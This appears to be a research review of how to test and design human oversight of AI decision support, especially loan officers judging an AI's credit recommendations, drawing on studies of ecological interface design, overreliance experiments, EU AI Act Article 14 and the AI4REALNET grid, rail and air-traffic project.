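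Operators' early experience with an AI may have a lasting effect on how much they rely on it. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed people sorting security alerts with an AI's help. Some checked its recommendations less and less before accepting them. Others met a misleading recommendation early on and kept overriding the AI even after it had improved. But the paper states that all participants saw the same sequence of alerts, so the early errors can't fully explain why the two groups differed. A stronger test would randomly assign half the operators to see an error among the first five cases and the other half to see none until case 30.

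The bank should therefore repeat the test over several weeks and change the AI's accuracy partway through. Accuracy might start at 80%, fall to 60% when a data feed stops, and recover after a repair. The test team can plot the share of right advice and the share of wrong advice that officers follow in each period to see how quickly they adjust.

Officers could also estimate how likely each recommendation is to be right. If their estimates average 90% but only 70% of the recommendations are right, they overestimate the AI's accuracy by 20 percentage points. None of the six studies that Fike and colleagues reviewed used a formal analysis of this kind.

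### Separating information, arrangement and caution

A new display based on the abstraction hierarchy might outperform the bank's usual screen because it arranges information by goals and constraints, because it contains information that the old screen lacks, or because its warnings make officers more cautious. To separate these causes, a test must randomly assign officers to at least five groups.

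| Group | What officers see |
|---|---|
| Unaided | The applicant's file, without the AI |
| Usual screen | The file, the AI's recommendation, the default score and feature attributions |
| Warning | The usual screen and a reminder that the AI is sometimes wrong |
| Plain list | The usual screen and a list of the limits, the break-even point and the expected loss |
| Arranged display | Everything in the plain-list group, organised by goals and constraints |

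Comparing the plain list with the usual screen shows the effect of extra information, and comparing the arranged display with the plain list shows the effect of arrangement, the subject of the theory behind ecological interface design. The warning group shows the effect of caution alone. If officers with the arranged display follow less wrong advice than those with the usual screen but have the same d′, they have probably just become more cautious. Comparing the other groups with the unaided group shows whether the AI helps at all.

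Comparing the arranged display with a plain list works only if both contain the same information. If the arranged display calculates the expected loss and the list gives only the figures that go into it, the test measures the effect of doing the arithmetic for operators as well as the effect of the arrangement. Before the main test, a few people should try to find every value on both displays. The list should also be in a neutral order, such as alphabetical, so that it doesn't group the values by goal.

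The arranged display probably also uses graphics, which could help for reasons unrelated to goals and constraints. A sixth group could see similar graphics organised by data source. All groups need the same amount of training and the same time limit, and the team should record how long each decision takes. A display that adds two minutes to every application may improve decisions simply because officers spend longer on the file.

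### Oversight beyond accepting and rejecting

Reliance scores measure only whether operators accept or reject the AI's advice, but operators also have to notice faults, diagnose them and respond effectively before it is too late. Suppose operators face 20 planted faults. They notice 16, correctly diagnose 12 of those, choose a suitable response to 10 and complete it in time for 8. A reliance score might credit them with all 16, because they rejected the AI's advice each time they noticed a fault, even though they dealt with only 8 of the 20.

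Diagnosis matters because one fault can affect many cases. An officer who rejects a recommendation on a hunch protects the bank from one bad loan. But if the officer discovers that income records stopped updating in March, the bank can correct every file with the same problem.

The time limit should come from the work domain. In the earlier air traffic example, the two aircraft are less than four minutes from collision, so a controller who finds the faulty position data after five minutes has failed. For an agent that changes 200 loans overnight, officers have to act before the changes go through.

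Unforeseen faults are the hardest to test, because anyone who plants a fault has foreseen it. The team can approximate them by asking people outside the project to choose some of the faults and keep them secret from the designers and trainers. Operators may not find the exact cause of such a fault in time, so the team should also record whether the operators kept the system within its limits, for instance by pausing the agent while they investigated. This test is particularly important for ecological displays, which are meant for unforeseen events.

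Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including those for credit scoring and hiring, to design them, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Annex III date from 2 August 2026.

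*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) summarises the abilities that the person in charge of oversight should have under the article, each of which suggests a test.

| What the person should be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand what the AI can and can't do | Ask which new cases the AI is likely to get wrong, and compare the answers with its results |
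| Stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much | Compare how often officers follow wrong advice early and late in a long session |
| Interpret its output correctly | Ask what a default score of 25% refers to and which limit it affects |
| Decide not to use its output, or override it | Score right and wrong advice separately, and check that officers have the authority to override |
| Intervene or stop the system | Plant a fault in a running agent and time the response |

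An auditor could instead use a checklist of simpler items, such as whether there is a stop button and whether staff have been told about automation bias. Langer and colleagues warn that such checklists, though efficient, may not ensure that oversight works. Experiments provide better evidence, but they cost more and may not carry over to other settings. A sensible compromise is to take the list of abilities from the law and use experiments to test those whose failure would do the most harm.

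Good test results would not prove that a bank complies with the law, because Article 14 sets no minimum scores. It also doesn't specify how often to repeat the tests, and Langer and colleagues leave open whether an update to the AI or a change of staff should trigger a new one. As a general standard, the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. For a bank, this means comparing the errors and unfair decisions that reach applicants with and without the officers' involvement.

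### Why a perfect score can still hide a problem

Suppose officers catch all 20 planted errors. This doesn't show that they never miss one. If their true miss rate is m, the chance that they catch 20 errors in a row is

(1 − m)^20

Officers who miss 14% of the AI's errors have about a 5% chance of catching all 20 errors in a test. A perfect score on 20 errors is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a miss rate of up to about 14%. If the AI gives 100 bad recommendations a year, officers could miss about 14 of them.

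The range narrows slowly as cases are added. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, officers would have to catch 59 errors without a miss, and for 1% they would need to catch 299. Estimates for each kind of fault are less certain because they rest on fewer cases. If the 20 errors include five of each of four kinds, catching all five of one kind is still consistent with a true miss rate of about 45% for that kind. These figures also assume that the errors are independent. Twenty versions of the same outdated payslip, or 20 errors that all went to the bank's best officer, would provide much less evidence.

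Planted errors are also far more common than real ones should be. Officers who find a mistake in every fifth application have good reason to keep checking. If the model is wrong only once in 100 cases, they get little practice at catching errors and have many reasons to stop checking. A test can include some long runs of correct advice before an error, but this makes it much longer. The bank could also occasionally add planted cases to ordinary work, as long as another check prevents them from reaching a real applicant. Over a year, this would give the bank more errors to count and show how officers behave when they aren't expecting one.

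## What experiments have found

Researchers have tested ecological displays mainly on people who run industrial processes by hand. A few later trials added automated advice, and very few have involved machine learning. The evidence is therefore weaker for situations closer to the loan officer's.

### Process control and nuclear plants

An ecological display draws the state of a plant from sensor readings, so a failed sensor makes the display wrong. Vicente and Rasmussen recognised in 1992 that operators might keep trusting it. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) review several relevant trials, most of them from process control, in *Ecological interface design: supporting fault diagnosis of automated advice*. They conclude that ecological displays are not vulnerable to sensor faults by default, and that much depends on how completely a display covers the abstraction hierarchy.

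In 2004, Reising and Sanderson compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, each with a minimal and a full set of sensors. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and the full set. Minimal instrumentation may compromise diagnosis with an ecological display, according to their paper's title.

The reservoir in DURESS shows how this can happen. Suppose nobody measures the outflow, so the display calculates it from the inflow and the change in volume. The mass balance then always appears to hold, because the outflow figure is derived from it. A leak would look like ordinary outflow. A loan display has the same weakness if it calculates every figure from the model's risk estimate.

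Ham and Yoon (2001) tested three ecological displays of a nuclear power plant's cooling system. Operators detected faults best with the display that explicitly showed the links between general functions, such as supplying water, and the physical laws those functions serve. Because all three displays were ecological, the result supports showing these links explicitly, although the displays may also have differed in content.

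A trial by Burns in 2000 is the most useful for separating the effect of a display's arrangement from the effect of the information it contains. Burns varied how closely the display placed related items in space and time. People noticed sensor failures fastest with the least integrated display, but they diagnosed the failures fastest and most accurately with the most integrated one, which contained no more data than the others. For a bank, this suggests keeping a simple alert to help the officer notice an outdated income record, and also showing the record next to the quantities it affects to help the officer diagnose the problem.

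Borst and colleagues report similarly promising results from two other process-control studies and one in aviation. However, they develop ecological displays themselves, and their review gives no sample sizes or effect sizes for the trials. Participants in these process-control trials controlled the plant manually. They had to understand a faulty process, but not decide whether to accept a machine's recommendation.

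Evidence from working nuclear control rooms is even more limited, as Lau, Jamieson and colleagues noted. Skraaning and Jamieson's more realistic trials tested agent transparency instead.

### Automated advice from faulty data

Borst and colleagues then ran an experiment with automated advice in air traffic control, using the solution space diagram with the highlights that connect each aircraft to its blocked zone. This is almost certainly the trial that Bijsterbosch described in 2015, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

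The 16 participants were students and staff from one department at Delft. All knew the diagram from earlier experiments or courses, and none had worked as an air traffic controller. Both groups of eight used the diagram, but only one group had the highlights, which make the means–ends links explicit. The experiment therefore tested the effect of the highlights and can't show whether the diagram is better than a conventional radar screen.

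Each participant supervised four measured scenarios with about 11 aircraft at a time. Two scenarios had orderly streams of traffic and two had aircraft crossing from many directions. Software gave four recommendations in each scenario and carried out each one after 30 seconds unless the participant responded. The researchers scripted the recommendations so that every participant saw the same ones at the same times.

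In one orderly scenario and one complex scenario, an aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one. This made three of the four recommendations wrong. Participants thought aloud as they worked and got credit for a diagnosis only if they identified the aircraft and explained that its reported position was lagging.

| Measure | Effect of the explicit links |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis of the fault | Better in the complex scenario (p = 0.046) |
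| Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice | No significant difference |
| Time to respond to advice | Longer in the orderly scenario with a fault (p = 0.046) |
| Number of diagrams opened | Higher in the orderly scenario with a fault (p = 0.035) |
| Agreement with advice | Generally lower in the orderly scenarios, with or without a fault |
| Workload | No significant difference |
| Manual commands | 167 with the links and 182 without, not a significant difference |

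The improvement in diagnosis is the main positive result, but it is fragile. Its p-value is just under the usual 5% limit, and it comes from one of many tests. The reported test statistic almost exactly matches a split in which seven of the eight participants with the links diagnosed the fault, compared with three of the eight without them. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives a p-value of 0.12 for that split.

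People who diagnosed the fault did not always reject the advice it had corrupted, partly because ten of the 16 participants, including most of those with the links, tried to take manual control of as many aircraft as possible. The simulator let them steer an aircraft only after the software had given advice about it, so they pressed "accept" or "reject" to get past the advice. Rejecting advice about a conflict left them with at least two manual commands to give, compared with at least one if they accepted it. The accept button was also above the reject button.

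A click on "accept" therefore didn't mean that the participant believed the advice. A bank could likewise overestimate its officers' reliance on the AI if they had to accept a proposed loan before they could edit the terms. Its records would show high reliance even if the officers changed every loan.

Some participants noticed a mismatch but misunderstood it. They thought the aircraft's reported position was off to one side, which would make the recommended manoeuvre inefficient but still safe. They accepted the advice and adjusted it, then had to correct the aircraft again because the real fault remained.

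Training might have made the links more useful. Most participants moved the mouse over one aircraft after another to find its blocked zone. Clicking on the zones near the recommended course to see which aircraft caused them would have been faster. Borst and colleagues deliberately did not teach this method, and only three participants discovered it. Two of those three rejected most of the wrong advice. Three people are far too few to prove that the method works, but a designer could easily teach it and test it.

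The links may also have made people less willing to follow any single recommendation. They showed participants other ways to resolve a conflict, sometimes by moving a different aircraft, but the simulator often didn't allow those solutions. Borst and colleagues see a dilemma, because showing operators everything that is possible gives them more reasons to disagree with a recommendation that is merely acceptable. In lending, this would help a bank that wants its loan officers to look for better terms, but hinder one that wants quick, uniform decisions and whose AI usually makes sound proposals.

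Researchers in road traffic management compared two ecological displays and varied the reliability of the automation. Both displays contained the information needed for the critical decisions, and one also followed the proximity compatibility principle. People finished the whole task significantly faster with that display because they gathered the information faster.

The automation's reliability did not affect how long people took to gather information, contrary to what the researchers expected. People did adapt their decisions to the reliability, even though neither display stated it. This is encouraging, but both displays were ecological, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have adapted just as well with a conventional one.

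### Domain knowledge in lending

Dikmen's experiments come closest to testing the approach with machine learning. They built on the work domain analysis of credit approval and gave non-experts knowledge about lending.

In Dikmen's online study, 100 participants gave their views of an AI used in credit approval. Adding domain knowledge to the explanations improved some of those views, and the results also depended on context. People's views of an AI are weak evidence of how they rely on it, as Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment showed.

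The second experiment measured how sixty participants behaved when investing in a simulated peer-to-peer lending market, where individuals lend to each other, with help from an AI assistant. Some saw domain knowledge on a separate display, some received it from the assistant, and some had none. Participants with access to domain knowledge relied less on the assistant when it was wrong. This is the best direct evidence that knowledge of the work domain helps people resist wrong advice from an AI.

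The accounts of this experiment differ on whether that led to better investments. The abstract of *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* reports that overall investing performance did not change, while the abstract of Dikmen's thesis reports better task performance. Neither explains the difference. The two phrases may refer to different measures, such as total return and the number of sound choices, but that is a guess.

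The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate improvement in returns. If the three groups were equal in size, 40 people had domain knowledge and 20 did not. With groups of that size, a difference would have to be nearly 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect, to have an 80% chance of being detected.

Even a real improvement in reliance might not show up in returns. An investor who rejects a bad loan may put the money into another bad one. Returns also depend on luck, since risky loans are sometimes repaid and safe ones sometimes aren't. Researchers testing whether domain knowledge improves decisions would do better to score each choice by its expected return at the time.

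*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a pilot study that also used peer-to-peer lending, found similar patterns with a very different kind of explanation. Participants followed right recommendations significantly more often than wrong ones, even without an explanation. They tended to be worse at telling the two apart when the AI also gave a predicted outcome for the loan. Most of the added overreliance came from recommendations not to lend that were paired with a negative predicted outcome. Decision performance was still about the same in all conditions.

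A predicted loss comes from the same model as the recommendation, so operators can't use it to tell whether the model is wrong. Any restated signal has this weakness. Dikmen's participants could also compare the advice with domain knowledge from lending experts. A loan display likewise needs information that doesn't pass through the model, such as the bank's experience with similar borrowers.

Where the domain knowledge appears may also matter. If the same assistant gives both a recommendation and the knowledge for checking it, the two could seem to agree, as may have happened in Feustel and colleagues' dialogues. Dikmen's design could test this by comparing the separate display with the assistant, but neither abstract reports a difference between the two.

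### Ordinary explanations

The largest recent trial comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine being the applicant in five credit decisions made with the help of an algorithm, and to choose whether to accept or challenge each one. Participants earned money for correct answers and knew that the algorithm could make mistakes.

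Everyone saw the same five applicants and outcomes. Participants received one of four explanations at random:

- **Data:** every input available to the algorithm, its source and the average for past applicants, including inputs that the algorithm ignored.
- **Features:** only the inputs that the algorithm considered, with their importance and the direction of their effect.
- **Combined:** the inputs that the algorithm considered, with their importance, direction, source and average.
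- **Combined with rule:** the same information plus the exact rule behind the decision.

The table shows the share of participants who judged each decision correctly. The figures for the last three groups may be off by a percentage point because they come from rounded differences.

| Decision | Data | Features | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
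| Correct rejection | 94% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Wrong rejection: false record of a debt collection | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Wrong rejection: relied on one input | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Wrong rejection: ignored a relevant input | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Explaining how the algorithm worked made people worse at noticing that its logic was bad, but did not change how often they accepted correct decisions. This means they had become worse at telling good decisions from bad ones, not more willing to accept decisions in general. They also felt more confident in these judgments.

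The false debt record was easier to catch because participants could compare the explanation with the applicant's profile. The other errors required judgement, since a participant could confirm that the algorithm had followed its rule and still miss that the rule was poor. In one case, the algorithm rejected an applicant with an income of £180,000 because of debt collections and ignored everything else. In another, it never considered an income of £280,000.

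Belton and colleagues offer this as one possible reason for the results. The other is that more text made the errors harder to find. The effect of the decision rule fits the first reason well, since adding the rule to the combined explanation lowered detection of the error of relying on one input by 12 percentage points. But the rule also made the explanation longer, so the experiment doesn't establish which reason is correct.

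The best explanation in this trial partly resembled a display of the work domain. It described the applicant's circumstances, including facts the algorithm had ignored, and gave averages for comparison, but did not describe the algorithm's logic. However, it contained no goals or limits, and all participants could see the applicant's income in the profile. The trial supports showing operators facts that the model leaves out, but it did not test a constraint display.

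It also suggests that a constraint display could fail if an officer checks that a default score is below the break-even point without asking whether the score is right. The designer can reduce this risk by showing the evidence for the score next to the limit.

The trial is also limited because its participants were consumers. All the wrong decisions were rejections, so it doesn't show whether people would catch a loan the bank should have refused. Every group received some explanation, so we can't tell whether any of the four explanations was better than none.

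**Telling people about limitations.** A bank might instead warn officers in advance about the model's weaknesses. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach with 418 people in the UK who rated an AI's assessments of skin lesions. Five groups received different introductions. One saw no example predictions, one saw confident ones, one saw unconfident ones, and one saw an example of each. The fifth group also learned that small changes to an image, such as blurring or rotation, could greatly alter the output.

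Participants then judged 15 cases. The screen always showed a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the image areas that influenced the model. Whether the introduction showed confident or unconfident examples made no difference. The group that learned about the image problem differed from the group without examples only in ratings of individual cases, and only against some of the performance benchmarks. Ratings did not become better calibrated as participants worked through the cases.

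Ventura and colleagues found that, on average, the particular set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from the AI's measured performance, while the introduction explained about another 3%. They infer that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions.

That inference is too strong, because the sets differed in the AI's accuracy. If everyone rated their trust at 70% regardless of what they saw, people whose cases the AI got right 70% of the time would look perfectly calibrated, while people whose cases it got right 90% of the time would be 20 points off. The set of cases would then explain much of the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed a difference in accuracy. The raw trust ratings are a better indication, and the set of cases explained only 6.4% of their variation.

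The experiment also measured only ratings, not whether people acted on the advice. Participants gave nearly the same answers when asked about their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. The safest conclusion is that a short introduction to a model's limits has a small effect on how people rate the model, but the effect on whether they rely on it is unknown.

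*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with a conversational assistant that let people ask for them. The assistant improved people's understanding of the AI and raised their trust, but people overrelied on the AI with both. Making the assistant more capable with a large language model increased overreliance. The researchers suspect that a false sense of understanding caused the overreliance.

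Other experiments have found clear benefits from ordinary explanations. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts made predictions and could delegate each one to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of the AI's general logic became better at judging their own ability, and they delegated more often and more effectively. The benefit appeared mainly when the explanation showed that the AI's logic differed from the expert's own.

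This result may differ from the others for several reasons. The participants were experts, who had their own method to compare with the AI's. They received the explanation before the task, as Pharmer and colleagues' participants did. They also decided whose judgement to use, rather than checking a recommendation that had already appeared. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI* describes the wider evidence on feature-based explanations as inconclusive, both for improving accuracy and for reducing overreliance.

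These results give a bank reason to explain the model's general logic in training and to be more careful about adding such explanations to every case. Officers who learn in training that the model ignores savings can look for applicants with large savings. If the same rule appears beside each decision, they may check only that the model followed it.

### Arrangement, extra information or caution

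Dikmen's participants with domain knowledge had more information than those without it. Their lower reliance on wrong advice might come from the content of that knowledge, from how it related the advice to lending, or just from having something else to consider.

Research on second opinions makes the last explanation plausible. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) gave people an AI's prediction together with judgements from their peers. Seeing the peers' judgements made people rely less on the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and the reduction was larger when the peers disagreed with it more. Any credible second source could have a similar effect, even without information about goals or constraints.

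To rule this out, we need to know how domain knowledge affects reliance on correct advice. Dikmen's abstracts report less reliance when the assistant was wrong but give no result for when it was right. If reliance fell in both cases, investors may have lost about as much by rejecting good advice as they gained by rejecting bad advice, which would fit the unchanged investing performance in the journal abstract. If reliance fell only for wrong advice, the case for domain knowledge would be much stronger.

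Encouraging operators to be cautious can also help, without any new display. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by the information-systems researcher Tian Lu, in which loan officers were more accurate and fairer when they were encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. The experiment is closer to a bank's situation than any of the simulator studies, because the participants were loan officers making decisions at work. A new constraint display would have to do better than such encouragement to justify its cost.

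Giving people less information can help as well. In an experiment on approving applications, some participants saw an AI's full risk score and others saw a coarser signal that divided the scores at a threshold derived from theory. The coarser signal led to more accurate approvals than either the full score or no AI at all, and it shortened decisions. Many participants preferred it and would pay for it. Part of the benefit may have come from the threshold showing people which differences in the score mattered for the decision, as a lending limit does on a constraint display. But the researchers chose the threshold to correct for the way people respond to a score, so it need not match any limit in the work domain.

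The main evidence that arrangement itself helps comes from Burns's trial, where the most integrated display improved diagnosis without adding data. Ham and Yoon's result supports the same conclusion. In the road-traffic experiment, placing related items together saved time. In Borst and colleagues' experiment, the links added no new measurements but spared people the work of matching aircraft to blocked zones. The links seem to have improved diagnosis in complex traffic, but not decisions about the advice.

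None of these trials used machine learning, and the lending experiments that did use it don't isolate the effect of how information is arranged. A display organised around goals and constraints can reasonably be expected to help a loan officer work out why a recommendation is wrong, if it contains independent evidence. There is much less evidence that it would help the officer reject more wrong recommendations while still accepting the right ones. For a bank that wants better decisions now, the evidence for encouraging officers to question the AI is more direct than the evidence for redesigning their screens.

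## What validation across domains would require

A display may not help a bank's loan officers even if a similar one helped people diagnose faults in a simulated plant. To find out how much of the evidence carries over, researchers have to break the claim that the display works into smaller claims and test each one in every new domain.

### Four separate claims

| Claim | How to test it | What could carry over | What needs new evidence |
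|---|---|---|---|
| The work model is right | Trace incidents through it that the analysts haven't seen | The method, and any physical law or accounting rule that both domains share | The new domain's purposes, limits and means–ends links |
| The signals are faithful | Change inputs, retrain the model, and compare scores with outcomes near the limit | The tests | The results, for every model and set of data |
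| Operators read the display correctly | Ask which limits hold and what an action would change | Findings about simple graphics, such as bars on a common scale | Unfamiliar shapes, and operators with different training |
| Decisions improve | Count how often operators follow right and wrong advice with each display | Perhaps the direction of the effect, in very similar work | The size of the effect and the cost of each kind of mistake |

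Each claim can fail while the others hold. If the bank's work model omits that fifty borrowers work at one factory, accurate scores and attentive officers won't reveal the danger. When decisions fail to improve, the team can use the results for the other three claims to find what to repair. Better decisions don't prove those claims, because a new screen might make officers more careful for a few weeks even if some of its limits were wrong.

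More of the evidence carries over between similar organisations. Another grid operator could reuse the general concepts in Hilliard and colleagues' model and check its own equipment and rules. Results on faithfulness, however, may not carry over even within one domain. For instance, Caraker and colleagues' attributions were unstable on simulated loans but not on real ones.

### Differences that should matter

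A display of limits should catch more errors where physical law sets the limits, because a reading that breaks a human rule might be a justified exception. Many domains have both kinds of limit. On a railway, two trains can't occupy the same stretch of track, but whether a high-speed train goes ahead of a freight train is a matter of policy. A trial should report results for each kind separately.

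The speed of the work matters even within one control room. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, asked operators at TenneT to think aloud as they worked. As an expected overload gets closer, the forecast becomes more certain but the operators have less time. From this, the researchers derived different designs for three timescales:

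| Timescale | What the operator needs | Main level of description |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | One plan that restores a safe state quickly | The plan and how to carry it out |
| Same day | A set of plans that can follow one another as the forecast changes | Trade-offs, such as cost against risk |
| Day ahead | Groups of plans for different weather forecasts | Goals and the overall situation |

If they are right, a display that helps with tomorrow's plan may not help ten minutes after a line fails.

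Expertise matters because lay users, unlike experienced staff, may have no plan of their own to compare with the AI's. The Financial Conduct Authority's trial with consumers is therefore a poor guide to how loan officers would behave.

Domains also differ in how quickly operators get feedback. An air traffic controller sees within minutes whether two aircraft stayed apart, while a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. With quick feedback, operators can discover where the AI tends to fail even if their display is poor. A good display should therefore matter more when feedback is slow, although its benefits are also hardest to measure then. Researchers would have to test this prediction.

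### Why a few domains prove little

Suppose researchers compare an ecological display with a plain list of the same information in three domains. In this invented example, the ecological display improves decisions by 0.5 standard deviations on a power grid and by 0.3 in air traffic control, but makes them worse by 0.1 in lending. The average effect is an improvement of 0.23 standard deviations.

With 200 operators in each domain, half of them using each display, the 95% interval for this average would run from about 0.07 to 0.39. That looks like a success, but it describes only these three domains. To say anything about domains in general, the researchers have to treat each domain as a single observation. They then have three numbers with a standard deviation of 0.31, and the interval is

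0.23 ± 4.30 × 0.31 / √3

or about −0.5 to 1.0. The multiplier is 4.30, instead of the usual 1.96, because three observations give a very rough idea of how much domains vary. The average effect could be large, zero or harmful. Testing 2,000 operators in each domain would hardly help if the three results stayed the same, because the uncertainty comes from the differences between domains. For the result in one new domain, such as hiring, the range is wider still, from about −1.3 to 1.8.

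If the true average and spread matched these figures, researchers would need about 16 domains to have an 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes zero. This estimate assumes a random sample of domains, but in practice researchers choose domains that have good simulators and willing operators, and such domains may resemble one another.

Testing in only three domains also leaves it unclear why the display failed in lending. Lending has more human rules, slower work and later feedback than the other two, and any of these differences could be the reason. Experiments within a single domain can separate some of these explanations. In a simulator, researchers can randomly give operators two minutes or twenty, and reveal the outcome of each decision immediately or only at the end. They can also test trainees and experienced staff on the same cases. The balance between physical law and human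 rules is harder to change without changing the domain, so additional domains would be most useful for testing its effect.

### A staged programme

Teams in every domain should first agree on a shared protocol that sets what they measure and which displays they compare, using the same comparison groups as the bank's test described earlier. They need a common outcome, such as the operator's ability to tell right advice from wrong, and a common way to treat time. For grids, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe the last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect in 15 minutes and the remedy takes 5, the operator has 10 minutes to decide. A bank can calculate the same quantity for an agent that will change 200 loans at midnight. Teams can then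 compare the share of faults that operators deal with in time, even across domains that run at very different speeds.

Existing professional exams could supply realistic cases. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) assess AI agents using a simulator curriculum that a regulator has certified for trainee controllers, with expert instructors taking part. The study evaluates the agents rather than how well controllers judge their advice, but the same scenarios could test controllers who work with an agent. Other regulated professions may have similar exams.

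**Signals and work models.** The next stage needs few operators. In each domain, analysts trace unseen incidents through the work model, and engineers check the signals from at least three families of AI model. One family isn't enough because, as Young found, the faithfulness of written reasoning varies greatly between families. The main trial should test every display with every model. If a display helps only with one supplier's model, the bank needs to know before it changes supplier. All the models should have the same overall accuracy on the test cases, or researchers won't be able to tell a better display from a better model.

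**Reading tests.** Operators then train on the display until they can say which limits hold, which ones a proposed action would break, and which figures are estimates. Without this stage, a trial might fail only because the operators had not learned to read the display.

Trained operators are scarce, and some tools have fewer than ten users. In the main trial, each operator can therefore use two displays on different cases, in random order, so that researchers can compare the same person's performance with each. Habits learned with one display may affect how the operator uses the other, and the random order only partly corrects for this. Several control centres could also share one simulator.

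The faults should include planted ones common to every domain, such as an outdated data feed, and others that the display's designers did not foresee. Teams could choose these unforeseen faults for each other's trials. For instance, railway specialists might choose secret faults for the grid trial, and a grid engineer outside the design team could check that they are realistic.

A simulator can also produce real agent errors, so researchers don't have to invent them. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator that runs up to 50 times faster than real time for a single sector, and 200 times faster for the simplest scenarios. Qualified controllers can watch and question the agent-run traffic, intervene in it and replay it. Researchers could run an agent through thousands of hours of traffic, collect its mistakes, and show them to controllers at normal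 speed among many correct decisions.

**Monitoring after deployment.** A trial tests only the model, staff and rules in place at the time. The bank should therefore repeat the signal checks for each new version of the model, revise the work model when the law or credit policy changes, and repeat the reading tests when new staff arrive. It should also keep counting how often officers catch planted errors.

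This count may take longer than managers expect. Suppose officers caught 80% of planted errors in the trial and now catch only 60%. The bank would need about 35 planted cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. At one case a week, that would take eight months, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then. At three cases a week, it would take under three months. Systems that learn from their operators need more frequent checks, because both the system and the operators change without any formal update.

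### AI4REALNET

The closest existing effort is AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic management. According to Bessa, in *AINETUS*, it has a budget of about €4 million and runs from October 2023 to March 2027. Its aims go beyond testing ecological displays and include new learning algorithms, ways for people and AI to learn from each other, and open simulators for evaluating both.

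Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe the project's shared framework, which distinguishes three arrangements: the AI assists while a person stays in full control, the person and the AI decide jointly, or the AI controls the system while the person directs it. The framework also lists four ways to support operators. The AI can explain, let them explore alternatives, use questions or alerts to prompt them to think, and show them patterns in their own decisions.

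Grid, railway and air traffic organisations described their work at a joint workshop. They made decisions in similar ways, but the consequences were mostly specific to each domain. Leyli-abadi and colleagues conclude that no single division of work between people and AI suits every case. This supports using the same validation protocol in each domain, but not assuming that the results will carry over. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also found railways and air traffic the most alike, so success in both would be weaker evidence that a method generalises than success in two unrelated domains. All three domains have trained operators and physical networks, which makes them a weak basis for predictions about lending or hiring.

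The AI4REALNET project runs its tests in simulators: Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report covering the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios. It also describes software that simulates cyberattacks and failures, and protocols for measuring workload, trust and user experience. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* describes two planned validation campaigns. A trial of displays could use the simulated failures as planted faults. To show that decisions improve, researchers would also have to count how often operators in the campaigns follow right and wrong advice.

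Few results from operators are available so far. As of March 2026, only one title in CORDIS's list of project publications refers to an evaluation with users. That paper, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025), reports a test of GridOptions in TenneT's control room with all eight of the tool's users, who were senior operators.

All eight operators completed a guided exercise of 11 small tasks. Four needed no help, two asked only about the drawings that show which switches to operate, and two needed help more often. Scores averaged 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust in AI tools. Three operators then worked more freely and rated the tool 92 for usability and zero for workload. The researchers had picked two of these three because they did very well in the guided exercise.

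The operators moved through the screens almost exactly as the designers expected, from an overview of the day to the overloaded lines, then to alternative plans and finally to the switches. This is some evidence that they could use the display as intended. It can't show that GridOptions improves their decisions, because the study had no comparison display and, as Viebahn and colleagues point out, no cases in which the AI's solution was poor. A workload of zero also suggests that the tasks were easy, and the researchers expect that a more stressful situation could give different results.

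The railway evidence comes only from software tests. *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland* (2026), by a team that includes members of AI4REALNET, tested a method for rescheduling trains after major disruptions. The method resolved all five scenarios, each of which ended in deadlock under the baseline. Dispatchers can inspect the method's reasons and adjust its policy within fixed limits, but the paper reports no user studies. *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments* (Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways AI could help network operators learn, and lists proof of concept in evaluation studies as a future aim.

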